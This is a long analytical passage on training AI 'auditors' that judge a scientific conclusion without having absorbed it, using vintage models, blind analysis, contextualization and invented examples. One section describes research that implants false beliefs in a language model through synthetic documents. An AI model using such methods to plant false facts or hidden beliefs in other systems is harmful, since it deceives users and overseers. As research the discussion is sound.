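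Citations can reveal a consensus even after the developer has cut the sentence that states it. If hundreds of papers cite the same early study of smoking in their opening paragraph, a model can learn that the study settled something. The developer could keep the study's data and remove the pattern of citations to it.

Writers often take C for granted in their *phrasing*. "She got lung cancer although she had never smoked" does not state that smoking causes the disease, but "although" makes little sense unless it does. Replacing "although" with "and" removes the implication while keeping the medical history. The phrase "smoking-related diseases" has the same problem, and a developer could replace it with a list of the diseases.

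*Gaps* are hardest to hide, because removing text creates them. If a blank marker appears wherever a text discusses smoking and the lungs, a model can learn that someone has censored the subject. Rathi and Radford suspect that their filtered models recognised medical text partly by learning which tokens they had and had not been trained on. A capable auditor that notices such a gap might guess that an accepted view about smoking exists, and then guess what it is. Deleting some unrelated claims in the same way would make the gap around C less informative, but would remove a little more text.

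A developer can measure these leaks by training two models, one on text that keeps the doubtful citations and phrases and one on text without them. Both training sets exclude the main studies, as before. The developer then compares the probability each model assigns to C. If, to use invented numbers, the first model assigns 60% and the second 20%, the odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the traces multiply the odds of C by 6, nearly as much as a good study would. If the probabilities are about the same, the developer can leave the traces in and keep the text around them.

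This test can only find leaks that the developer thought to look for, because traces left in both models raise both models' answers. It is also expensive. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors, although filtering the text added less than 1% to the computation. Oji and colleagues saved money by continuing to train an existing model, but an existing model has usually learned C already.

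## Models trained only on text from before the conclusion

A developer who trains a model only on text written before anyone believed C does not have to search that text for paraphrases of C, telltale citations or loaded phrases. Researchers have begun to train such models, usually from scratch, and call them *vintage* language models. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 does not reliably suppress what it learned about later years, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

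A cut-off date also seems to remove the conclusion while keeping the text that teaches people how to judge it. Someone writing a handbook of medical statistics in 1930 could not use the link between smoking and lung cancer as an example, because it was not yet accepted, and must have taught the comparison of death rates some other way. Students learned from such books, so the books must have contained enough worked examples, which Kuhn called exemplars.

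### What a cut-off date removes and what it leaves

A cut-off date removes everything written later, whether or not it has anything to do with C. An auditor with a 1930 cut-off could read about Snow and cholera, but not about the case-control studies of smoking, the proof that the odds ratio approximates the relative risk, the limit on how common a confounder must be, or Hill's viewpoints. Moving the date to 1960 would restore most of these. But the 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues that sets out the limit on confounders also argues for C, so no single date excludes C and keeps all of the method.

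Old text also contains what experts used to believe about C, so an auditor trained on it picks up their opinion, even though the developer wanted one free of the field's opinion. To use invented percentages, suppose those experts thought C very unlikely, and the auditor gives it 2%. The same two studies that took an open-minded auditor from 20% to 95% would move this one's odds from 1:49 to 81:49, or 62%.

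### talkie, a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the best-documented vintage model. It has 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. For comparison, they built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on web text.

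talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, and worse on knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions were unfair to a model from 1930, and removing these roughly halved the gap. Say the twin scored 60% and talkie 40% on all the questions, and 60% and 50% on the fair ones (again, made-up figures). Ten of the 20 missing points would then be ignorance that the developers intended. The other ten would be the worrying part for an audit, since they concern things that people already knew in 1930.

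Levine and colleagues suspect that bad transcription and differences in subject matter explain some of the remaining gap. Everything in the corpus was originally on paper, and the software that converted scans to text garbled many pages. In a controlled test, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems built on language models make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. A developer who used one to improve an auditor's competence could therefore introduce C into its training text.

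An auditor trained only on old text can also seem less competent than it is because the test questions are in modern English. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and other models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Keeping only scenes that a reader in 1800 would recognise, such as cooking and fishing, hardly changed TypewriterLM's score of 36%. Rewriting those scenes in old-fashioned prose raised it to 40%, but lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66% to 54%. Anyone measuring how much competence a vintage model has lost should therefore word the test questions in the English of its training period.

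A developer could try to teach a vintage auditor later methods during the audit. Levine and colleagues tested something similar by showing vintage models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asking for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly with size. For now, if a developer explained case-control studies to talkie, it would probably copy the worked example more readily than it would apply the method to a new disease.

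### How later knowledge gets in

An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list the laws of the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.

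Luo and colleagues found that their model, TypewriterLM, had picked up the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to the library catalogue, which dated every volume of a journal by the year of its first issue, so volumes from the 1960s passed a filter set at 1913. This kind of leak is especially bad for an audit, because a medical journal founded in 1880 and still printing in 1964 is exactly where C would appear.

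To estimate how much had leaked overall, they asked several models about 1,744 historical events. talkie correctly described 53.3% of the events from before its cut-off and 0.9% of those from after it, or about nine out of 1,025. When they also required the right year, the figures were 34.5% and zero. An average over ordinary events probably understates the risk that C gets through, because an accepted conclusion is written about a great deal, and the leaks that Levine and colleagues found in talkie concern some of the most written-about events of the century.

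Both teams also measured how surprising a model finds a sentence, in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{sentence})}{\text{length of the sentence in bytes}}$$

If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of $2^{-120}$, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. For talkie, descriptions of nearly 5,000 events became more surprising after the cut-off, most noticeably for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A developer could apply the same measure to statements of C. High surprise would be evidence of ignorance but not proof, since Luo and colleagues found that models with the expected rise in surprise could still have leaks.

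Modern models are also used in the later stages of training. To train talkie to answer questions, Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, trained talkie towards the ones it rated higher, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and the smaller version wrote in listicles afterwards. A change in style is fairly harmless, but a judge that has learned C may also rate answers that fit C more highly, and the developer would see no sign of this in the training text.

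Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern knowledge out of the later training by accepting an answer only if all its words came from a particular passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote or filtered some of the questions. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as a vintage model whose developer had used answers written freely by modern models, so the stricter rule did not reduce performance much on that comparison.

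Larger vintage models may solve some of these problems and worsen others, since Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get harder to control with scale. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to have a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, that summer. They thought they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. In October, Wilkowski's Polish article *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (2026) blamed a shortage of ready-to-use historical text. Both the estimate and the reported shortage may be right, because much old text exists only as poor scans.

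### Machina Mirabilis and the pull of older physics

The independent researcher Michael Hla used Machina Mirabilis to test whether a model could reach conclusions from after its cut-off, in this case quantum theory and relativity. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens written before 1900.

One prompt described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim violet light can do this where bright red light cannot, which is hard to explain if light is simply a wave. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. Another prompt described a person in a closed lift who cannot tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. This thought experiment led Einstein to general relativity. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises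 the results from an article in *Nature*. In one answer the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of quanta, but it did not develop the idea. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books without connecting them to the observations.

Hla also trained the model further on physics texts of the period, which seemed to strengthen its preference for classical ideas. This result matters most for an audit because those texts teach a physicist's skills through nineteenth-century theory, so the skills become entangled with the older view instead of with C. A developer who tried to restore a vintage auditor's competence with more textbooks of the same age could make it less likely to accept C, however good the evidence.

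These answers come from only one small model, though, and there are other reasons not to rely on them. Modern models were used in the later training and the grading, so the remark about pulses might have come partly from them, and a grader trained on Einstein's answer may read it into a vague sentence. The prompts were also chosen with hindsight, whereas physicists in 1900 had hundreds of puzzles and nobody had told them which ones mattered.

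The failures are even harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues found that Hla's model, which they list as GPT-1900, answered 36.7% of easy grade-school science questions correctly and 23.9% of harder ones. Guessing would give about 25%. A model this weak at school science would not discover relativity, whatever period its training text came from.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious version in New Delhi in February 2026. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), developers would give a system all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In a more detailed form of the test, experts choose a discovery without telling the developers and assemble the literature that preceded it. The system may ask for the result of any experiment that was possible at the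 time. It passes if it produces a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

An auditor's job is easier than the Einstein test, because the developer can include C among the hypotheses the auditor is given to judge. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test, but many could judge general relativity once Einstein had written it down. Failing the test would therefore be only weak evidence that a vintage model couldn't carry out an audit.

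In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot pass this test. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he divides reasoning into three kinds. *Deduction* works out what follows from given rules, *induction* finds a general rule in many observations, and *abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but lack the kind of abduction that general relativity required.

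The argument against induction is that Newton's theory already fit almost all the data. The theory requires that an object's weight and its resistance to being pushed depend on the same mass, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was extra movement in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any error to reduce, and might well have produced Vulcan as the explanation. Deduction could not supply the starting assumptions of general relativity either, because it needs assumptions to begin with. Einstein found the crucial one by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof. Zahavy concludes that a machine would need to simulate physical experience, which a model trained on text cannot do.

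The history supports the first part of this better than the last. Einstein got there by imagining a fall, but there may have been other ways. Zahavy allows that an AI system could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations, which would be a reason to look for a new theory even with no new data. The paper also doesn't test any models, though 张 reports an experiment that lends its argument some support. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and the model came up with a different wrong law for each planetary system.

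Hassabis's 1911 cut-off is also too late to test Zahavy's argument. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and it was in print well before 1911. A model with a 1911 cut-off would already have the assumption that Zahavy says it cannot invent. The remaining work was mostly finding the equations, which Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive from Einstein's assumptions. Testing whether a model could invent the assumption would require a cut-off before 1907. Hla's model has one, but the prompt about the lift gave away much of the idea.

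This disagreement may not matter for an audit. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy distinguishes inventing a new kind of cause from picking the best explanation among known candidates, as a doctor does with a patient's symptoms, and accepts that language models can do the latter. Deciding whether smoking, a hidden gene or uneven diagnosis best explains the death rates is a choice among known candidates. A model's inability to invent a new kind of cause would matter only if nobody had listed the true explanation.

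### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers stronger evidence that AI systems can reach conclusions missing from their training text. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an old problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis, announced the result that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* Lean, a proof-checking program, has certified the proof, and human experts have worked through it. Nobody had found the proof before, which kept it from the system at least as reliably as any filter or cut-off date could have.

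This rules out the simplest form of scepticism, that language models can only repeat what people have written. It is weaker evidence against Zahavy, who expected deduction to keep improving and limits the proposal about simulated experience to the physical sciences. Still, hard proofs seem to need some invention. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan called the refutation a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions but drew on ideas already in the literature.

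In the Aaronson-Ambainis case, though, the system had the conclusion, which Aaronson and Ambainis had published as a conjecture, and lacked the argument. An auditor should instead have the evidence and lack the conclusion. The Erdős case is closer to an audit, since the system overturned a published conjecture. It did so without anyone withholding the conjecture, which might suggest that withholding is unnecessary.

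In mathematics, it mostly doesn't matter whether the auditor already knows the conclusion, because a proof can be checked regardless of who produced it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system finds a valid proof of a true theorem 30% of the time, and that a proof checker wrongly accepts a proof of a false one once in a million. An accepted proof then favours the theorem by a factor of 0.3/0.000001, or 300,000, even if the system had absorbed every opinion in the field. In the case of smoking, if an auditor with the field's prejudices reports that no plausible confounder is strong enough to explain the association with disease, no program can certify that judgement.

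Mathematics is also easier in the other ways discussed so far. A proof does not depend on records made by people who believed the theorem, or on instruments calibrated by assuming it, and the definitions fully specify the question. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, the Yale researcher John Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but is less sure about the confusing observations with which interesting physics begins. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that a valid proof settles a mathematical question, but a consistent physical theory can describe a universe other than ours. The recent proofs are good evidence about an auditor's ability to reason, but they do not show whether it could judge evidence gathered by people who believed C.

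### Why the effect of the date is hard to isolate

Vintage models might seem to provide a direct measurement of what ignorance of later conclusions costs. Luo and colleagues' results show why they don't:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens of old text | Easy school science | Earlier events recalled, with the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |
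| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | – | 50.8% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | – | 77.4% | – |

(The science scores are for models without conversational training, and the recall figures for versions with it.)

Among the three vintage models, those trained on later text score higher, but they also have more parameters and more training text. talkie's 12.5-point lead over TypewriterLM in science could come from 17 more years of discoveries, nearly five times as much text, or its greater size. The modern GPT-2 XL almost matches talkie with an eighth of the parameters, which suggests that the text matters a lot, but this comparison doesn't show whether its date or its cleanliness is responsible.

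The modern twin is a better comparison because it has the same architecture and computation. But its training text still differs from talkie's in date, transcription errors, subjects and prose style. As a control similar to random removal, the developer could train a third model on modern text with the same kinds of transcription error added and the mix of subjects matched as closely as possible. If this model scored much like talkie on questions that were fair in 1930, talkie's lower scores would be due to bad text. If it scored like the clean modern twin, the missing decades would be the more likely cause.

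Comparing models with closer cutoff dates leaves fewer unrelated differences between them. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained separately on the scientific papers, patents and web pages available by the end of that year. Each model's list of word fragments also comes only from text of its own period. The 2018 and 2019 models therefore differ in little except one year of writing. If a field came to accept C during that year, the two models should differ noticeably on C and hardly at all on neighbouring questions. These models only fill in missing words, so they could not carry out an audit, and few conclusions gain acceptance in a single year. But a developer could use the same design with larger models.

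Models can also be tested in invented worlds, which removes the need for a cutoff date. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider this alternative to historical tests in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) examines models on invented physics. The developer knows the right answer, and it can't leak from old journals. Such tests could measure how well a model reasons from unfamiliar evidence. But unless the developer invents one, these worlds have no profession that has spent decades building its textbooks and instruments around a mistake.

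Even with the existing models, a success would be more informative than a failure. If talkie read the later studies and judged the smoking question well, it would have done so despite the transcription errors and with little or no help from the modern consensus. If it judged badly, the cause might be those errors, the missing methods, the beliefs of 1930 or the model's modest size, rather than the withholding of C.

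## Ways to keep the material and hide or mark the answer

Filtering, unlearning and cut-off dates all take text away from the auditor. Physicists and forensic scientists also risk finding what they expect to find, but they can't unlearn their training, so they keep the data and methods and control when they see the answer. If an auditor can work similarly, premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is too strong, because withholding C would not always require withholding the material that relies on it.

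### Hiding the result of a measurement

A physicist measuring a quantity must decide which readings to discard, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for mistakes. If the result is visible throughout, it is tempting to stop as soon as it matches the accepted value. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman looked for signs of this bias in past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They used chi-squared, a statistic that adds up how far measurements fall from a given value, relative to their margins of error. Chance alone should have produced a total of about 83. The total was 131 when they compared each measurement with the previously published average, and 250 when they used the modern value instead. The measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what they believe now.

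This is fairly weak evidence of bias. Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves, and they concede that a shared technique with an unnoticed fault would have the same effect. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, adds that the big jumps in the values came with big improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had changed their techniques.

*Blind analysis* prevents this kind of bias whether or not it is common. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which depended on an angle in the apparatus. According to Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Dunnington had a machinist choose an angle somewhere around 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when the rest of the analysis was complete. Physicists who search for rare events now often hide the region of the data where the events would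 appear, and open it after they have fixed their rules for selecting data. When they measure a number, they can have a computer disguise it:

$$\text{displayed value} = \pm 1 \times \text{result} + c$$

The computer chooses the sign and the constant *c* at random and keeps both secret.

Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 10.0 and a physicist's data currently give 12.0. The computer has selected a minus sign and *c* = 37.4, so it displays −12.0 + 37.4 = 25.4. The physicist then finds that a detector may have been reading high and corrects for it, which changes the display to 26.2. The physicist can see that the correction matters, but not that it has brought the result closer to 10.0, so the only reason to keep it is that the detector really was reading high. At the end, the computer displays the sign and *c*, and the physicist calculates the result as (26.2 − 37.4)/(−1) = 11.2.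 Disguising the result doesn't change its margin of error, so the physicist can work on that throughout.

Blind analysis removes no data or methods, so it reduces competence only slightly. The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter, had to reveal the hidden sign early to finish studying its possible errors, and Golub argues that blinding makes faults harder to find. Golub also cites a team that was looking for a rare decay of a particle called the pion and overlooked a signal about a hundred times stronger than the limit set by an earlier experiment. But this example seems to support blinding, since the team reportedly had nothing hidden from it and missed the signal because it trusted a published result.

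*The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) warns that figures and tables can also give away a hidden result. In the BABAR experiment, anyone could see roughly how large the effect was, and in which direction, by comparing two curves on a graph, so the physicists flipped one curve and shifted both.

None of this hides a theory that everyone knows. The physicist in the example knew that the accepted value was 10.0 but could not compare the result with it. An offset can keep a number secret because the number exists only in the data. But an auditor that has learned that smoking causes lung cancer already knows that the relative risk is well above 1, whatever the computer displays. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that physicists do not use the offset for significance tests, which are used to judge whether there is an effect at all. Many accepted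 conclusions are about whether an effect exists.

A developer could instead hide the names, giving the auditor the lung cancer data as "exposure X" and "disease Y". Scrambling labels is one technique of blind analysis (Stanford News, 2015), which the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter said should be used more widely in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. The auditor could still choose a method, calculate the odds ratio and work out how common a confounder would have to be to explain the association. But it could not judge whether a gene might plausibly incline people towards X without knowing what X is, and it might still guess smoking from a tenfold risk that takes decades to appear.

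Hiding the names would therefore suit the early part of an audit. The auditor would settle its statistical methods before seeing the names and mark anything it changed afterwards. MacCoun similarly wants researchers to label their later analyses as "post-blind" and less credible. This would stop C from influencing the choice of method, but not the judgement about confounders. It also wouldn't correct for doctors who looked harder for lung cancer in smokers because, as Klein and Roodman stress, blinding doesn't fix faults in how people collected the data.

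### Showing the evidence before the answer

A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a print from a suspect. An examiner who studies the suspect's print first may see its features in a smudge. *Biased and Biasing* connects this circular reasoning with the FBI's wrongly matching a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

The remedy is *sequential unmasking*. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and four colleagues, 2015) proposes a version in which examiners record what they see in the trace, and how confident they are of each feature, before they see the suspect's sample. They can then revise their notes within limits. For example, they might be allowed to add features but not delete any, and changing something they had been sure of might require a second examiner.

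There is good evidence that knowing the expected conclusion can bias an examiner. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used DNA evidence from a real rape case. One of the attackers had named other men as part of a plea bargain, and the original examiners could not exclude one of those men as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same evidence to 17 other examiners without this background. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original finding. The case was not set up as an experiment, though, so the original examiners may have differed from the 17 in other ways.

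In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people without forensic training to compare a photograph of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers told participants that one candidate had a record of similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time and one had served in the military, and randomly varied which face got which story. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% picked the candidate with the record, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the veteran. Because the stories were assigned at random, the faces can't explain the difference. In a separate task, a high confidence score from a computer made a face look more similar to the culprit's but did not make people pick it more often.

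It is less clear that changing the order of information helps. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 lay participants used a scoring tool to judge how likely an offender was to reoffend. Irrelevant details about the case biased their judgements equally whether they read them before or after using the tool. Critics objected that sequential unmasking would leave out irrelevant details, and that the researchers had told participants the correct score after they used the tool. But the second point makes the result more worrying, because participants who had just seen the correct score still moved away from it.

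The result of an audit should probably be the verdict the auditor gives before seeing the field's opinion. This is easier with a program than with a person, since a developer can save a copy of the auditor from before the reveal and return to it at any time. For example, the false expert notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment could not have changed any verdict that a developer had recorded before showing the notes to the auditor.

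Sequential unmasking lets the auditor eventually see everything, including reviews that argue for C, so premise 3 is false for any material that the developer can hold back until the audit. Dror and colleagues list five sources of bias: the trace, the suspect's sample, the details of the case, expectations from past experience, and the examiner's organisation and culture. The order of presentation mainly controls bias from the suspect's sample. C would reach a language model mostly as an expectation from its training, which sequential unmasking does not control, so the developer would still have to withhold C from the training data or present it differently there.

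### Recording who said what

LawZero, an organisation that develops what it hopes will be safer AI, plans to rewrite each claim in a model's training text as a report that somebody made it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this method *contextualization*. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a report that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though the claim is false. A model that learns to predict the rewritten text learns what Ptolemy thought, and has to infer from the rest of the evidence whether he was right. The developer puts statements it treats as known facts in a separate style, and users write their questions in that style.

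An ordinary textbook might say that smoking causes lung cancer. The contextualized version would say that the textbook's author asserted this in a certain year. A death certificate would become "the doctor recorded lung cancer as the cause of death", which is better than the original for an audit because it leaves open whether doctors missed cases among non-smokers. The auditor keeps all the data, methods and worked examples, and the design directly contradicts premise 3.

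However, it also doesn't keep the auditor ignorant of C, because the auditor learns that nearly everybody accepts C. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a contextualized model would learn more about those people without necessarily coming to agree with them. That seems right for flat-Earth claims, because much other evidence contradicts them, but it is less reassuring for C, which competent people accept and few dispute.

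How much their agreement teaches the auditor depends on why it thinks they agree. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 4 on C, or 20%, and reads ten textbooks that assert C. Suppose also that one author's independent judgement is four times as likely to favour C if C is true. If the auditor treats the ten authors as independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4^{10} = 262{,}144$$

and it is practically certain of C before it looks at any data. If it realises that all ten copied the same review, they count as one judgement, the odds become 1/4 × 4 = 1, and it gives C 50%. (The figures are again made up.) Contextualization supplies the names and dates that an auditor would need to notice the copying, but the auditor still has to use them.

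A language model may not do so by default. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that when claims in the training text conflict, models favour the more frequent claim or the one from sources that look trustworthy. An accepted conclusion has both advantages, and attributing it to its sources makes their standing more obvious. *The Scientist AI* describes contextualization but reports no experiment on it, so it doesn't show whether a model trained this way would overcome these tendencies.

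The developer also has to decide what to write in the style reserved for facts. Stating C in that style would defeat the purpose, and so would including estimates of the deaths that smoking causes, since they assume C. This requires the same judgements as filtering, but being too cautious does less harm. If the developer mistakenly attributes a fact to a source, the auditor can still infer that it is true, whereas it can't infer much from a deleted document.

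A developer could measure the field's remaining influence by giving the auditor reversed studies, as in the earlier comparison between an auditor that had never learned C and one that had partly retained it. If a contextualized auditor changes its conclusion about as readily as one that never learned C, knowing the field's opinion has done little harm.

### Replacing the examples

Another approach is to rewrite the textbooks so that other examples teach what smoking used to teach. This denies premise 4, that nothing else can supply what goes missing. Cholera and the nickel refinery can replace smoking in many lessons, but for some the developer may have to invent an example because no good real one exists. Those lessons would then depend on whether a model learns from an invented example as it would from a real one.

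Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models accept invented facts. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They had a language model turn this description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, papers and textbooks, mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and continued training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the mixture. They did this for 24 false facts of four kinds:

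- events from after the model's original training text ended
- earlier events that could easily have happened but did not
- technical falsehoods that sound right, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane
- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The models learned most of the facts. One taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Training on varied texts worked better than training on paraphrases of a single description. The models accepted claims that contradicted basic knowledge less consistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law.

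An invented example should therefore contradict nothing else the auditor has learned. A made-up dye that causes kidney disease in the workers of a made-up factory would probably be fine. The claim that smoking is harmless would be a bad choice, partly because it could be false. The auditor would also still have learned about soot and chimney sweeps, and might end up like the model with two laws of gravity, denying C when asked about it directly but relying on C when criticising a study. A developer who tested it only with direct questions would not notice.

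Even a harmless invention can change more of a model's beliefs than the developer intended. The false law of gravity changed one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A made-up dye that damages kidneys could likewise make an auditor too suspicious of real dyes. If nine in ten invented studies find a real cause, the auditor may learn to expect a real cause that often, so the developer should include plenty of exposures that turn out to be harmless. The examples could also reveal C if the language model that writes them has learned C and bases the invented dye too closely on tobacco.

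The same experiments are evidence against a much easier design, which is to leave C in the training text and tell the auditor to ignore it. Slocum and colleagues told their models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. The instruction reduced the models' belief in the invented facts only slightly. Most of those beliefs survived a debate in which another model pointed out contradictions, and in a smaller test, longer reasoning made no consistent difference. The researchers had implanted these beliefs deliberately, but there is no obvious reason why an auditor would find it easier to ignore a conclusion that appeared in far more documents.

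### Pairing an ignorant auditor with an informed one

People who work blind usually have a colleague who can see what is hidden from them. *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that a blind analysis needs at least two parties, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. In *Sequential Unmasking*, the letter that introduced the method of that name, a case manager decides what to test and the analyst sees only what the task requires. MacCoun suggests that in a clinical trial, one team could know the results and watch for danger to patients while another analyses the data blind. A developer could divide an audit between two AI systems in the same way. This design is inferred from those practices, and the sources do not test it on AI systems.

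The *ignorant auditor* would train without C, by whichever method does the least damage. The *informed auditor* would have ordinary training, including C. For the audit, the informed auditor would remove titles and verdicts that reveal C from the main studies, but keep the counts, the methods and the readings that earlier researchers rejected. The ignorant auditor would then read the edited studies, together with a list of hypotheses that includes C, and record a verdict.

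This denies premise 4, because the audit supplies what training left out. It should work better for data than for methods. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts from a passage they were given, but talkie mostly copied the programs it had just seen. An auditor should therefore probably learn its methods in training.

The informed auditor's own verdict would add little, since it would probably endorse C whether or not C is true. The informed auditor would be more useful for explaining disagreements. Suppose the ignorant auditor gives C only a 30% probability. That could mean that C is doubtful or that the auditor lacks something it needs. The informed auditor would then supply what might be missing, one item at a time, and the developer would record the ignorant auditor's probability after each. If the probability rises to 85% after a table showing how strong real confounders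 tend to be, the table supplied competence the ignorant auditor had lacked. If it stays at 30% through all the evidence and rises only when the ignorant auditor learns that the profession accepts C, the auditor is deferring to the profession, and the developer should keep the 30% figure.

The main danger is that the informed auditor reveals C without stating it. Klein and Roodman tell the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to tiny, unconscious movements by the people watching, and he failed once nobody in the room knew both numbers. An informed auditor that speaks up only when the ignorant one strays from C would give the same kind of cue. If objections were equally likely to count for or against the claim that smoking is harmless, five in a row against it would happen by chance only 1 time in 32, and a capable auditor could infer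 C from the pattern.

The developer could require the informed auditor to give the same number of objections to every hypothesis before it sees the ignorant auditor's verdict. But the informed auditor could still make its objections to C weaker than its objections to the other hypotheses. A safer arrangement would use several informed systems, each arguing for a different hypothesis, so that those arguing against C have a reason to look for the best objections. The developer could test for cues by running the same procedure on questions whose accepted answers are known to be wrong. If the ignorant auditor tends to reach those wrong answers even when the evidence points the other way, the informed systems are revealing them.
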